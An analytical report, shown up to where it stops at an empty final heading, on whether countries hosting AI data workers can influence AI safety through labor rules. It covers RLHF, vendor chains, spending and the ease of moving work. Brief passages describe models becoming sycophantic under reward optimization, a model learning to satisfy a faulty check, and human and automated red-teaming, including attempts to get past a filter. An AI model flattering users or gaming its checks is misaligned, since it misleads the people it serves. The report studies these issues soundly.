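# Labor standards for AI data work as a way for states without frontier developers to influence AI safety

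## The human work behind AI models and the argument for regulating it

Data work is the human labor that produces, labels, rates, tests or filters data for AI systems. It includes annotation (attaching labels, ratings, corrections or model answers to training data), red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave so that someone can fix the fault) and content moderation (checking whether what users or models write follows a set of rules). The most prominent buyers are frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, mainly in the United States and China. Many of the workers live elsewhere, in countries such as Kenya, Ghana, India and the Philippines that have no frontier developer to regulate. Nobody knows how many data workers there are. As The Wire's *India Wants to Lead the AI Race* makes clear, the World Bank's estimate of 154 to 435 million covers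 the whole online gig economy, of which data workers are an unknown part, though it is sometimes cited as a count of data workers alone.

A country that hosts data workers but no frontier developers might still influence AI safety by regulating the labor those developers buy. It could certify vendors, require audit trails that let outsiders check who did a piece of work and on what terms, or attach labor conditions to government purchases. Decent pay and protection from trauma are worth having regardless of their effect on AI models. Whether they would also make the models safer depends on how the work feeds into training.

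### How one prompt passes through training

Developers first train a language model to predict the next words in a very large body of human writing, a stage called pre-training. The resulting model is knowledgeable but odd to talk to. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a strong pre-trained model, continuing an unfinished sentence about who was US president in 2006. It named George W. Bush and then moved on to online gambling rules and plant breeders' rights. A model that had also gone through the later stages of training, called post-training, answered in two sentences.

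Much of post-training relies on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers, the developer trains a second model to predict which answers people prefer, and an algorithm adjusts the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly.

In the same book, Lambert uses an example prompt from someone who is panicking about a presentation they have to give tomorrow. The work starts with a person writing that prompt. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese article whose title means "their new job is teaching AI to replace them", describes what this work looks like now. Katya, a former content marketer who lost her work to ChatGPT, joined a project at Mercor, a company that sells training data. Several hundred people on the project were writing questions that a user might ask a chatbot, then an ideal answer to each, then a long list of the criteria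 that make the answer ideal. A single task took hours, and workers at a later stage reviewed the results.

Next, the model in training produces two or more answers, and a rater chooses between them. In Lambert's example, one answer bluntly tells the speaker to practice, sleep and stop overthinking, while the other sympathizes and then suggests a single run-through. The rater might mark the preference on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle, though some early work used eight points, which rules out ties. Either way, the developer typically reduces the rating to which answer the rater preferred. The rater only judges which answer is better, so neither has to be correct. When several people rate the same pair, the developer combines their votes, for instance by majority.

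The developer then fits the reward model, a network that takes any prompt and answer and returns a score r. Under the usual formula, Bradley–Terry, the predicted chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))). Equal scores give 50 percent, and a one-point lead gives A about 73 percent. Training adjusts the scores until these predictions match the raters' choices. If raters keep choosing sympathetic answers, such answers earn higher scores, including on prompts that no rater saw.

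After that, the language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. A popular variant, direct preference optimization, skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the raters' choices. The score only approximates what people want, and optimizing hard for it exaggerates its flaws. If raters favor long or flattering answers, often without being told to, the model can become long-winded and sycophantic.

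Red-teamers then attack the tuned model. One might write a prompt in which the same panicking speaker asks for an anonymous threat that would get the event cancelled. If the model writes the threat, the developer can train on the transcript as an example of what to avoid. *The invisible layer protecting data workers in global AI value chains*, a policy brief from the Global Solutions Initiative, describes red-teaming as the newest form of data work.

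Moderators label text like that threat by type of harm, and the developer uses the labels to train a filter, a separate program that screens the model's inputs and outputs. In the best-known case, *Time* magazine found that Kenyans labeling data for ChatGPT's filter got through 150 to 250 graphic passages in a nine-hour shift and earned under $2 an hour (recounted in Okolo and Tano, 2024, *Moving toward truly responsible AI development in the global AI market*). Social media moderators' decisions also become datasets that companies use to train automatic detection (Pidoux, Tighanimine and colleagues, 2025, *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa*).

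According to Lambert, AI models now write most of the example answers that developers use in early post-training. The models also do some of the rating, though nobody outside the companies knows how much. Lambert thinks humans are still needed for tasks at the edge of what models can do and for establishing the right answer.

### The chain of contracts

Few data workers have a contract with the developer whose model they help train. The developer instead hires a vendor, which is an outsourcing firm or online platform that supplies the workers. In a typical deal, as Lambert describes it, the developer and vendor agree on instructions, which are often intricate and cover many edge cases. The vendor then delivers ratings of model answers in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks. The developer expects to discard more of the early batches than of later ones because of poor quality. Ratings work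 best when workers judge answers from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a developer cannot rely on a stockpile of old ones.

The vendor may use its own staff, subcontract the work, or post it on a platform it owns. With each link in this chain, the worker knows less about the company at the top. Du and Okolo (2025), in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*, cite Kenyan labelers on Remotasks who did not know that Scale AI, a large supplier of training data, owned the platform. Katya's managers spoke only of "the client". Pidoux and colleagues mapped 17 data-work firms, traced their operations to 43 of Africa's 55 countries, and report that some contracts call data annotators customer service representatives.

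*Fragmented Responsibility* (2026), a study that the Aapti Institute, an Indian research group, wrote for Germany's development agency, GIZ, describes this distance as deliberate. It lets the company at the top save on wages and leave responsibility for working conditions to its contractors, an arrangement that Kenyan moderators have challenged in lawsuits against Meta. The savings are large. GIZ's companion study, *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026), compares the roughly $15 an hour that US contractors earned working on ChatGPT with the Kenyan rate.

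The companion study identifies six types of employer, including in-house services such as Microsoft's and an Uber pilot that offers labeling tasks to drivers in India, but two forms dominate. In a business process outsourcing (BPO) office, people work on site under managers for a firm such as Sama or Teleperformance. These are ordinary jobs, but usually short ones. Of 63 workers who told Pidoux and colleagues about the length of their contracts, 15 had less than three months, 22 had six to twelve months, and seven had no contract. Most respondents were moderators in Kenya who had already left their jobs, so the sample may well overrepresent bad experiences.

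Online platforms such as Appen and Amazon Mechanical Turk post tasks to people they treat as independent contractors, and software does much of the managing. Most labor protections do not apply to these workers. The work now includes much more than low-paid image-tagging. One worker, Katya, answered an advertisement for copywriting from $45 an hour, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) lists laid-off professionals, underemployed writers and recent graduates with advanced degrees among the people who do such work. This work is no more secure, and Katya's first project stopped two days after she started. *Where does AI come from?* (Tubaro, Casilli and colleagues, 2025) compared data work in France, Madagascar and Venezuela and found that firm-like arrangements offer more stability than marketplace-like ones, though both put outsourced workers at a disadvantage. A government inspector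 can visit an employer's office, but a platform may have nothing in the country except its workers.

### Labor rules, data-quality rules and safety rules

A labor rule governs how an employer or platform treats workers, including their pay, hours, health and dismissal. The clearest new example is Convention No. 193, which member states of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations' labor agency, adopted on June 12, 2026. Human Rights Watch's *ILO Adopts Landmark Treaty on Gig Work* (2026) welcomed it as the first global treaty to set binding standards for gig work. Digital Watch's *ILO adopts Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention 2026* lists data work among the kinds of work it addresses. The ILO's question-and-answer page, *How will the new convention n°193 promote decent work*, explains that the convention protects the self-employed as well as employees and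 that states must apply it to intermediaries on their territory, but that it binds only the states that ratify it. It probably does not cover an outsourcing office that is not a platform. An article in The Wire describes the same gap in India, where rules for platforms would cover only part of data work.

A data-quality rule governs the labeling process. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) lists the developer's choices in this process as whom to select as raters, what instructions to give them, how to check their answers, and how to combine the answers when raters disagree. A state might, for example, require three raters for every item or a minimum time on each. Writing such a rule well is difficult because the right requirements depend on the raters' role. Coyne argues that raters may stand in for the developer's own judgment, supply evidence about some fact, or have their own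 say as representatives of the public. High agreement is a good sign when raters apply the developer's policy, but it is the wrong thing to look for when they represent a divided public. Outsiders can see little of how developers make these choices. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of published documentation, found nothing on how Google trained or screened the labelers for its Gemini models beyond a broad assurance that the data met the company's best practices.

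A safety rule governs what the finished model may do, or what a developer must show before releasing it. One example would be a ban on releasing a model that gives usable help with a biological weapon. People in the labor movement also use "safety" to mean the safety of workers, which causes some confusion. The Global Center on AI Governance co-hosted a workshop in Nairobi in April 2026 that took AI safety to include whether a system is "safely made", and therefore the physical and mental health of the people who label its data. That is a reasonable use of the word, but a safety rule as defined here is about the model's behavior.

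A government could pass one kind of rule without achieving what the others would. If Kenya tripled raters' pay and the developer left its instructions unchanged, the raters would be much better off. The reward model might stay the same, or it might improve because the raters were less exhausted and more careful. We would need evidence to know which would happen.

### What turns a rule into a lever

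A rule is a governance lever when it changes the behavior of someone the state could not otherwise command. To do this, it must apply to a person or company within the state's reach that would lose more by refusing than by complying, and the state must be able to detect violations. The change in behavior must also affect what the state cares about, so a good labor rule could still fail to improve AI safety.

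Most countries fail at the first step of regulating frontier AI, which is finding a company to make demands of. *Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026) argues that a country may have no such company if it hosts no computing hardware, holds no documentation and makes up a small part of the provider's market. Each company in the chain can honestly point to another one abroad. Data work is an appealing target for regulation because, unusually, it is a part of producing a frontier model that takes place inside such a country.

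States without a frontier developer can influence AI data work as hosts of the workers or as buyers of AI. A host state, such as Kenya or the Philippines, can write labor law for the workers, send inspectors, and decide who counts as an employee. A buyer state can set conditions on companies that want to sell to its public or private customers. Norway, for example, requires companies to look into working conditions along their supply chains. GIZ draws a similar line between supplier and sourcing countries, although its sourcing countries include the United States, which can regulate its frontier developers directly. India is a host state with a market big enough to make it a buyer state as well. Buyers are at a disadvantage because the data work is over by the time they get a model. The Open Data Institute has noted that British organizations now use ready-made models whose labeling and safety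 testing they often cannot trace.

### The argument in six premises

Labor rules can give states without frontier developers influence over AI safety only if six conditions hold. The sections below test each one separately.

1. Frontier training needs this labor. If AI models could take over the rating and checking at no loss, a state that controlled the labor would control nothing the developer wants.
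2. The work cannot easily leave. A developer that dislikes a rule can respond by exit, moving the work to another country, another vendor or another method.
3. Better conditions change models in ways that matter for safety. More careful labels would have to affect such things as whether a model helps with an attack, and not only its tone.
4. A state's rule can bind the developer as well as the vendor. Otherwise the vendor bears the cost, or closes, and the developer hires a different one.
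5. Outsiders can check compliance, in offices and on platforms alike.
6. Governments would want to use the lever, even when they are competing with their neighbors for the same jobs.

The argument's premises raise different problems for host states, where the data work is done, and buyer states, where the AI products are sold. The risk that regulation will drive work abroad falls mainly on host states, because a buyer state's customers stay where they are when labeling moves from Nairobi to Accra. A buyer state can often regulate the developer directly as the seller, but it has to check on workplaces in countries where it has no inspectors. A host state can inspect those workplaces more easily but has less direct influence over the developer.

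The argument also needs all six premises to hold, so it is weaker than any one of them. If each premise had an 80% chance of being true and they were independent, the whole argument would have about a 26% chance of holding. This estimate is rough because the premises are related (for example, developers will hesitate to move work they badly need) and most of them can be partly true. In that case, a state would gain some influence over training, but less than if all six held fully.

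## How much frontier training still depends on human data work

Labor rules give a state influence over training only if developers would struggle to replace the labor. Developers still buy a great deal of human data and spend more on it each year. But they no longer need people for several tasks, including some that directly affect safety, and much of the added spending goes to professionals rather than to the large labeling workforces of countries like Kenya.

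### What developers spend

Developers publish very little about how much human data goes into a model, so outsiders rely on vendors' revenue, leaked forecasts and informed guesses. The best available total is from *Feeding the machine*, an article in The Verge (Dzieza and Field, 2025). Investors and industry insiders roughly estimated that developers were spending over $10 billion on training data in 2025, with about five companies accounting for most of it.

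Individual vendors' revenue is easier to establish. The Information, a US technology news site, obtained a financial document from Mercor, and *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarizes it in Chinese. The site's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* (Hornstein and Weinberg) covers Handshake, a student job site that now supplies experts. The Scale AI figure below is Bloomberg's, as quoted in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* (Zhu and Kang), and the Surge AI figure is a press estimate cited by Dzieza and Field. For comparison, the table includes two developers' spending on computing. Anthropic's figure comes from its filing to sell shares, as reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026), and OpenAI's comes from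 Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*.

| Company | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $614 million in revenue | First half of 2026 |
| Handshake | Nearly $1 billion in revenue from AI training | 2026, annualized |
| Surge AI | More than $1 billion in revenue | 2024 |
| Scale AI | About $870 million in revenue | 2024 |
| Anthropic | $8.9 billion spent on computing and infrastructure | First half of 2026 |
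| OpenAI | About $50 billion committed to computing | 2026 |

Companies that develop general-purpose models provided about 91 percent of Mercor's revenue over six months, or roughly $560 million. Anthropic alone spent sixteen times as much on computing in the same period, though some of that paid for serving customers. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, by You, puts the company's computing spending at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter. OpenAI's proportions look similar. Its 2026 commitment is about triple its 2025 computing budget, which implies a 2025 budget of around $17 billion. ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and training environments in 2025, or about 6 percent of that amount.

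Developers' budgets as a whole still go overwhelmingly to computing, although Zhu and Kang estimate that in 2024 data labeling cost about 3.1 times as much as the computing for leading models. That ratio is fair for the narrow comparison it makes, between labeling vendors' whole revenue and the computing for only the final training run of each released model. Epoch AI finds that developers spend most of their research computing budget on experiments and only a small share on final runs.

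A developer that spends only a small share of its budget on human data work may still need that work, and it could afford to pay more for it. If a labor rule had doubled OpenAI's bill for experts in 2025, the increase would have equaled about 6 percent of its computing budget. Delay or disclosure would probably bother a developer more than higher wages.

Forecasts of spending disagree. According to ForkLog, OpenAI's spending on experts and environments is projected to rise to $8 billion by 2030. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's internal documents predict $14 billion loss in 2026 according to report* describes a forecast that the company's cost of acquiring training data will fall from $500 million to $200 million a year by the end of the decade. The two forecasts may cover different things, since "acquiring training data" could include licenses for books and news. Neither is strong evidence on its own.

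Chinese developers buy from some of the same vendors. Forbes put the six largest Chinese labs' spending with US data-labeling firms at about $500 million a year, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026).

### How developers replace people, and what people still do

**AI feedback.** A model can take over the rater's job by applying a list of written principles. Anthropic published the best-known version, constitutional AI, in 2022. Given the earlier prompt that asks for an anonymous threat, the model drafts an answer, criticizes the draft against one of the principles (say, a rule against helping to intimidate people) and rewrites it. The developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. Then the model compares two answers to the same prompt and picks the one that fits a principle better, and the developer trains a reward model on many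 such choices, as it would on human ratings.

In Anthropic's Constitutional AI experiment, people did not have to rate answers for harm, but they still wrote the principles used in training and rated answers for helpfulness. They had also written about 42,000 of the attack prompts, and a model generated about 140,000 more.

Filters also rely less on human labels now, at least at Anthropic. In 2025 the company described a filter that it had trained on synthetic examples instead. People wrote rules about what to block, and language models generated harmful and harmless texts to match. Human testers then spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get past a prototype. It is unclear how far other developers have followed. Still, this weakens the case for using labor standards to influence AI safety, because the labels that most obviously concern safety are also among the easiest to generate from written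 rules.

To make synthetic data, a developer gives a strong model a large set of prompts, uses another model or a program to remove bad answers, and trains a new model on the rest. People supply some of the prompts and check samples. The strong model also learned from human data, so part of the human labor happened earlier. Epoch AI notes that companies behind the frontier can train on data that frontier models generate. Those companies benefit from the raters' work without hiring any raters, and a labor rule would affect them only through the original developer.

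Training with automatically checked rewards uses problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts a math problem or coding task many times, the program compares each result with the known answer or runs a set of tests, and training reinforces the attempts that pass. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 showed how well this works in mathematics and programming. Nobody rates the answers, but someone still has to write problems with reliable checks, which is hard. Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese article on the data industry, reports that OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming tasks, after checking 138 of them and finding serious faults in 59.4 percent. The set was used to test models, not train them, but a faulty check does more damage in training because the model learns to satisfy it.

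A training environment is a simplified copy of the software or files a person would use at work, where a model can practice a task by trial and error. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), which tests models on tax work, illustrates the labor involved, with 50 environments containing 1,789 files. In one task, a client who moved out of her condo in August 2024 wants to know whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The model correctly found that either date would qualify her for a tax break, but did not warn her that she would lose it if the sale slipped past about the end of August 2027. A program can easily check the arithmetic, but it took someone who knows tax work to see that the answer should include the deadline.

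Experts write grading rubrics, which list what a good answer must contain. One OpenAI medical rubric, for a question about an unresponsive neighbor, rewards a model for advising the user to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and it has 16 other criteria. Dzieza and Field report that writing one rubric often takes ten hours or more, and that developers order tens to hundreds of thousands of them for a single training run. At ten hours each, 100,000 rubrics would take a million hours, or about 500 people working full time for a year. That is a lot of labor, but it involves far fewer people than the hundreds of thousands Scale once organized to label data.

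In automated red-teaming, one model writes attacks, the model under test responds, and a third model judges whether the response is harmful. The developer can train the attacker on these verdicts so that it finds more weaknesses. This produces far more attacks than human testers could write. People still decide what counts as harm, check a sample of the verdicts and look for kinds of attack that the attacking model has not tried. Finding new kinds of attack is probably the hardest of these tasks to automate, because an attacker that learns from its successes tends to repeat them.

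### From cheap labels to paid experts

For years, vendors competed on how many people they could supply cheaply. Scale's Remotasks platform, for example, had workers draw boxes around stop signs and traffic cones. Chatbots required more expertise, since judging medical advice takes medical training, and in early 2024 Scale asked Mercor for 1,200 software engineers. Software remains the field in most demand, followed by finance and consulting, though one vendor told Dzieza and Field that it had received a request for woodworking.

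Pay has risen accordingly. Surge pays around $30 an hour. ForkLog reports that about 20 percent of the contractors at Labelbox, another vendor, earn over $90 an hour and nearly 10 percent earn over $120, while the Kenyans who labeled data for ChatGPT's filter earned under $2. Huxiu found that demand in China had moved from labels to tasks, environments and programs that check answers. A record of a user's steps through a piece of software sells for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440), and a complete record of a work task for around 10,000 yuan. Huxiu also relays reports that some vendors pass off synthetic data as expert work by getting experts to put their names to it.

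OpenAI's GDPval, which tests models on the work of 44 occupations, gives some idea of who these experts are. OpenAI created its more than 1,000 tasks with professionals who averaged 14 years of experience, according to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*. Because GDPval is a test, this doesn't show how many such people contribute to training.

The vendors' headcounts also do not establish how much frontier training depends on human data work. TrustList's *Mercor raises $750 million at a $20 billion valuation* repeats Mercor's claim to have more than five million experts in its network, but the company has said that about 30,000 work in a given week.

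None of these figures are broken down by country, so it is harder to establish where the experts live. The most direct evidence is from TechCrunch. *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won’t share* reports that Mercor was among the first data startups to recruit highly skilled workers in the United States, whereas vendors like Scale had hired contractors in poorer countries for fairly simple labeling. Competitors have since copied this approach. Handshake recruits from the alumni of more than 1,000 universities and advertises its physicists from Berkeley and Stanford. Much of the best-paid work has therefore probably moved to rich countries.

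Not all of the data work has moved. Mercor began as a way to hire software engineers overseas, and 茄子 describes its experts as a worldwide pool. Pareto started out selling the services of executive assistants in the Philippines and now sells training data. India has plenty of programmers and doctors. But a host state would need different rules to protect an expert who can find other work and bargains alone with a platform than to protect a thousand moderators in one office.

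### Is the dependence shrinking?

There is a decent case that frontier developers' demand for human data work is temporary. A columnist at The Information argues that data vendors have no lasting advantage over one another and that their boom may soon pass. The data vendor Mercor expects model developers to provide less than a third of its revenue by 2030. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor has bought a company that makes training environments, which some researchers think could replace human feedback for certain tasks. The industry has also seen sudden collapses. Appen, an Australian vendor that relied on five technology companies for 80 percent of its revenue, was worth over $4.3 billion in August 2020 and under $130 million by late 2025.

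None of this shows that developers are buying less human data. Mercor's forecast could come true because other customers grow faster, and people still have to build environments. Appen lost its place while spending on human data was rising. Daniel Kang, who wrote the cost estimate with Zhu, told The Verge that if developers were right about where AI is heading, the need for human data would fall as models improved. Dzieza and Field observe that the opposite seems to be happening. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Foody (2026) makes the stronger claim that demand for specialized knowledge compounds as models get better. Foody runs Mercor and so has an interest in saying this, but Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70 percent higher than a year earlier, while AI was progressing rapidly.

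The evidence fits better with a shift toward fewer, more important human contributions. Zhu and Kang's smallest example is SkyRL-SQL, a model that turns questions into database queries about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o. Its developers spent $360 on computing to train it on 600 examples. Zhu and Kang estimate that 600 good annotations would cost about $60,000. Each example matters much more to the finished model than one rating among a million would.

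Frontier training still needs human labor for now, but it depends much less on labor that a host state can regulate. Training would suffer most if experienced engineers, doctors and lawyers refused to do the work. Many of them are in the United States, and they spend most of their time making models better at paid work. Red-teaming is the main safety task that still needs people, because developers want them to look for what automated attacks miss.

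### What is left in the host states

Dzieza and Field report that developers still buy the older kinds of data work, and Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, told them that the new forms of training complement the old ones. Image and video labeling continues, but much of it is for cars, shops and cameras, so a rule on it would mostly affect companies other than frontier developers. Moderation remains a large employer in Kenya and the Philippines. Its main customers are social media companies, some of which, like Meta and Google, also train large models. A state that set standards for moderators could have some leverage over Meta and Google, but it would have much less over OpenAI or Anthropic, which run no comparable platforms.

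Testing in local languages is probably these states' strongest source of leverage. One model can translate an attack into Swahili or Tagalog and another can judge the reply, but both may miss the same slang, so the developer needs a fluent person to check. Some fluent speakers live in London or Los Angeles, but most Swahili speakers live in East Africa, and a developer who wants to know how a threat would sound in Nairobi this year will have to ask someone there.

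## Where the workers are and how easily the work moves

A host state has leverage over a developer only if the work would be hard to get done elsewhere, and most data work wouldn't be. A developer that needs fluent Swahili speakers, for example, may be able to hire them outside Kenya. One large platform has left several countries at short notice, and the biggest buyers use so many vendors that they can drop one without much trouble. Some work is hard to move, but it needs few people.

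### What is known about the workforce

Most of the data workers whom researchers have studied live in Africa, South Asia, Southeast Asia and Latin America. Pidoux and colleagues found no official statistics on data workers in Africa, so they collected what companies publish about themselves. They list 3,047,956 employees for Africashore, an outsourcing firm, which would make it a larger employer than Walmart. They also list 410,000 for Teleperformance Nigeria and 82,000 for Majorel Kenya, which look like the parent groups' worldwide staff.

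For India, The Wire's *India's Data Workers* relays a better estimate from the staffing company TeamLease, of 50,000 freelance annotators on international platforms and 20,000 full-time annotators in 2024. The government can't check this estimate because its labor force survey has no category for the work. The nearest category is data entry clerks, which also covers people who operate photocopiers and embossing machines. Forecasts for the industry vary widely. India's software trade association expected the country to do more than $7 billion of annotation by 2030, while a research firm quoted by ThePrint expects the Indian market to reach $603 million in 2032. The two may define the market differently, but a nearly twelvefold gap makes the forecasts of little use for government planning.

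*Securing US AI Supply Chains* (Sajjad, 2025) puts the number of crowd workers in the Philippines at more than 2 million. That is almost 30 times the Indian estimate, though the Philippines has less than a tenth of India's population, so the figure probably includes everyone who does piecework online. There are hardly any statistics for Latin America. *From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) surveyed 30 annotators and found that most of the work was in Venezuela, Colombia, Chile and Peru, where political and economic turmoil had made other jobs scarce. AFP (2025) interviewed a Venezuelan woman who does this work in Medellín, Colombia. She works for five platforms and earns 5 to 25 US cents per task.

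Pidoux and colleagues note that outsourcing companies choose locations for old colonial ties as well as labor costs, as French companies have done in Madagascar.

The most careful count is for the United States, which is not a host state. Oxford Economics' *The Economic Impact of the Data Annotation Industry* (2025) estimates that nearly 200,000 people there earned money from annotation in 2024, after adjusting for people who work on several platforms. Of those surveyed, 84 percent had at least a bachelor's degree. Scale AI commissioned the study, according to The National's *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'* (2025). The total includes anyone who did a little annotation on the side, but it is still nearly three times the Indian figure. AWU-CWA, a union of workers at Google's parent company, and the nonprofit TechEquity surveyed 160 US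 workers and found that the poor conditions reported in poorer countries are widespread in the United States too.

A particular developer's workers are even harder to locate. *Decoding Alignment* reports that the people who labeled data for Anthropic's early research, published in 2022, all lived in the United States. For its later models, Anthropic says only that it works with several data work platforms. The Kenyan or Philippine government therefore can't find out what share of any frontier developer's data workers live in its country, which is the first thing it would want to know before making demands.

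### Data work compared with computing power

People who want to govern AI through its inputs usually start with computing power. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons it is a good target. It is detectable (outsiders can find it), excludable (whoever controls it can deny it to others), and quantifiable, and a few companies dominate its supply chain. The paper rates other inputs on the same four properties, including data (the datasets themselves) and talent (researchers and engineers). Data work resembles both, since it is labor that produces datasets. The last column below extends the ratings to data work.

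| Property | Computing power | Data | Talent | Data work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Medium | Medium in offices, low on platforms |
| Excludable | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Concentrated supply chain | High | Low | Medium | Low |

Labor inspectors can find an outsourcing office, though it is less conspicuous than an AI data center, which can draw as much power as tens of thousands of homes and can be photographed by satellite. Of the 67 workers who told Pidoux and colleagues where they worked, 37 worked only on site and three worked only from home. Most of these workers were moderators in Kenya, though, and other kinds of data work are easier to hide. Toloka and Sigma AI, two of the firms that Pidoux and colleagues mapped, hire African labelers without a nearby office. ThePrint found that many Indian labeling start-ups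 had given up their offices to save money.

Data work is less excludable than computing power, meaning it is harder to deny to a particular developer. A chip that is busy with one developer's model can't work on another's, and only one buyer can have an hour of a person's work. But whoever holds a chip can cut off its user, and a government doesn't have that control over its citizens' labor. It can close an office, but it would struggle to stop someone with a laptop from taking tasks, and few governments would want to. It also can't take back labels that a vendor has already delivered, since the developer can copy them forever. Most importantly, a developer that loses access to Kenyan labor can still use workers in other countries.

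**Quantifiable.** Vendors measure data work in great detail. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (Arends, 2026), a worker at Sama, a San Francisco outsourcing firm whose Nairobi staff labeled data for OpenAI and Meta, described checking in by biometric scan while software recorded productivity and even bathroom breaks. A government with access to such records would learn a lot, but it would have difficulty comparing one hour of work with another. Two chips of the same model do the same arithmetic, but an hour a doctor spends on a grading rubric has little in common with an hour spent tagging photos.

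Data work is spread across far more companies than the production of advanced AI chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of those chips, using machines that only ASML in the Netherlands makes. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, written by Silva for the Dutch research center SOMO, cites a database of almost 500 companies in data collection and labeling. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia use at least 30 of them. Amazon appears to use 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. These counts are minimums because Silva could rely only on public information.

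One vendor can also cover several countries. The annotators for *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of how well AI models operate a computer, all came through a single vendor. Of the annotators, 56 percent were in India, 24 percent in Nigeria, 8 percent each in Brazil and Pakistan, and 4 percent in Ethiopia. The researchers wanted a range of countries to capture different habits of computer use. Still, a vendor that already has qualified people in five countries could probably do without workers from one of those countries.

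### Chokepoints and data embargoes

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that buyers can't get around. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, traces the idea to the economist Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that a country can turn other countries' dependence on its trade into political power. Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman updated the argument in 2019. They argued that a state controlling a central point in an economic network can deny others access (the chokepoint effect) and learn from what passes through (the panopticon effect).

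Akimitsu measures how concentrated each layer of the AI supply chain is by summing the squares of the suppliers' percentage market shares. A monopoly, such as the one in the most advanced chip-printing machines, scores 10,000, and US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. The *OSWorld-Pro* workforce would score about 3,900 if each country is counted as a supplier, mostly because 56 percent of the workers are in India. That score is not enough to establish that India is a chokepoint. Akimitsu stresses that the measure is informative only where buyers would struggle to find a substitute, and the vendor for this one project may have been able to hire in Pakistan instead.

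Akimitsu also argues that raising the price of an upstream input barely affects the cost of the final product, because the input is such a small part of that cost. The danger for the buyer is losing the input altogether. If that is right, a host state can use data work as a chokepoint only if it is able to withhold the work, and raising wages would not be enough.

Sajjad believes that something like this is coming, warns of "data embargoes" already emerging in Kenya and India, and describes data supply chains as the main choke point for US technology. As evidence, Sajjad cites Kenya's national AI strategy for 2025 to 2030, which favors processing data locally and could stop foreign companies from exporting raw datasets without approval, and changes to India's data protection law that impose stricter duties on companies sending personal data abroad.

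Both policies concern information collected in the country, such as medical records or voice recordings. A rater in Nairobi often judges text that a model wrote on a server abroad, and it's not obvious that a rule on exporting Kenyan data would cover the rating. Kenya could write a rule that did, but it would then be banning the export of its own workers' output. Sajjad expects companies to respond to such restrictions by doing the work at home or moving it elsewhere, spending some money and losing some time. That response would defeat the embargo, so the warning is weaker than it sounds. Sajjad is also trying to persuade Washington to require labor audits, which is a reason to emphasize the threat.

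A state can also lose a chokepoint by using it. In 2019, Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea, and South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers, as Liu (2026) describes in *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*. Annotators are much easier to replace than those chemicals were.

In data work, vendors mostly depend on developers more than developers depend on them. Silva found that a single client sometimes provides between 14 and 48 percent of a vendor's revenue, while the client has a dozen other vendors. By Hirschman's reasoning, this gives the developer power over the vendor.

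### Moves at short notice

The clearest case of a platform leaving is Scale AI's Remotasks. It emailed its Kenyan workers that it was ending operations in their location from March 8, 2024, and had already taken them off their projects. The email, which Wanga (2024) quotes in *Popular online gig site Remotasks ceases Kenyan operations*, gave no reason. Gold, citing the news site Rest of World, reports that Remotasks also cut off workers in Nigeria and Pakistan that month. In *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers*, Okinyi (2024), who was one of the workers, says that thousands of accounts were closed in African countries.

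This case shows how easily a platform can leave. Remotasks had no lease to break and apparently did not have to consult anyone. The case does not prove that regulation drives work away, because Kenya had no law on data annotation at the time, and AFP reports that it still had none in October 2025.

In 2024, Google ended its contract with Appen, whose US raters had been training the model now called Gemini. A year earlier, some of those raters had won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour after a union campaign. Google said it wanted efficiency and would give the work to new suppliers. The contract had provided about 30 percent of Appen's revenue, and Appen cut at least 100 employees after losing it. Silva, who describes the case, doesn't claim that the raise caused Google's decision. The timing fits, but Google could have had other complaints.

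The second move came after Meta announced in June 2025 that it was buying 49 percent of Scale AI. Google quickly cut ties with Scale. According to press reports that Silva cites, it wanted to keep Meta from learning about Google's strategy, priorities and data. Google had reportedly been spending $150 million a year with Scale. Other clients followed, and a month later Scale announced that it would cut 200 employees and 500 subcontractors.

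Switching vendors is also getting easier. Amazon's cloud service includes a marketplace of labeling vendors that the company has screened for security, so a customer can choose another from a list. Google and Microsoft offer similar services. Silva found no sign that any of the three screens vendors for working conditions.

### What resists moving

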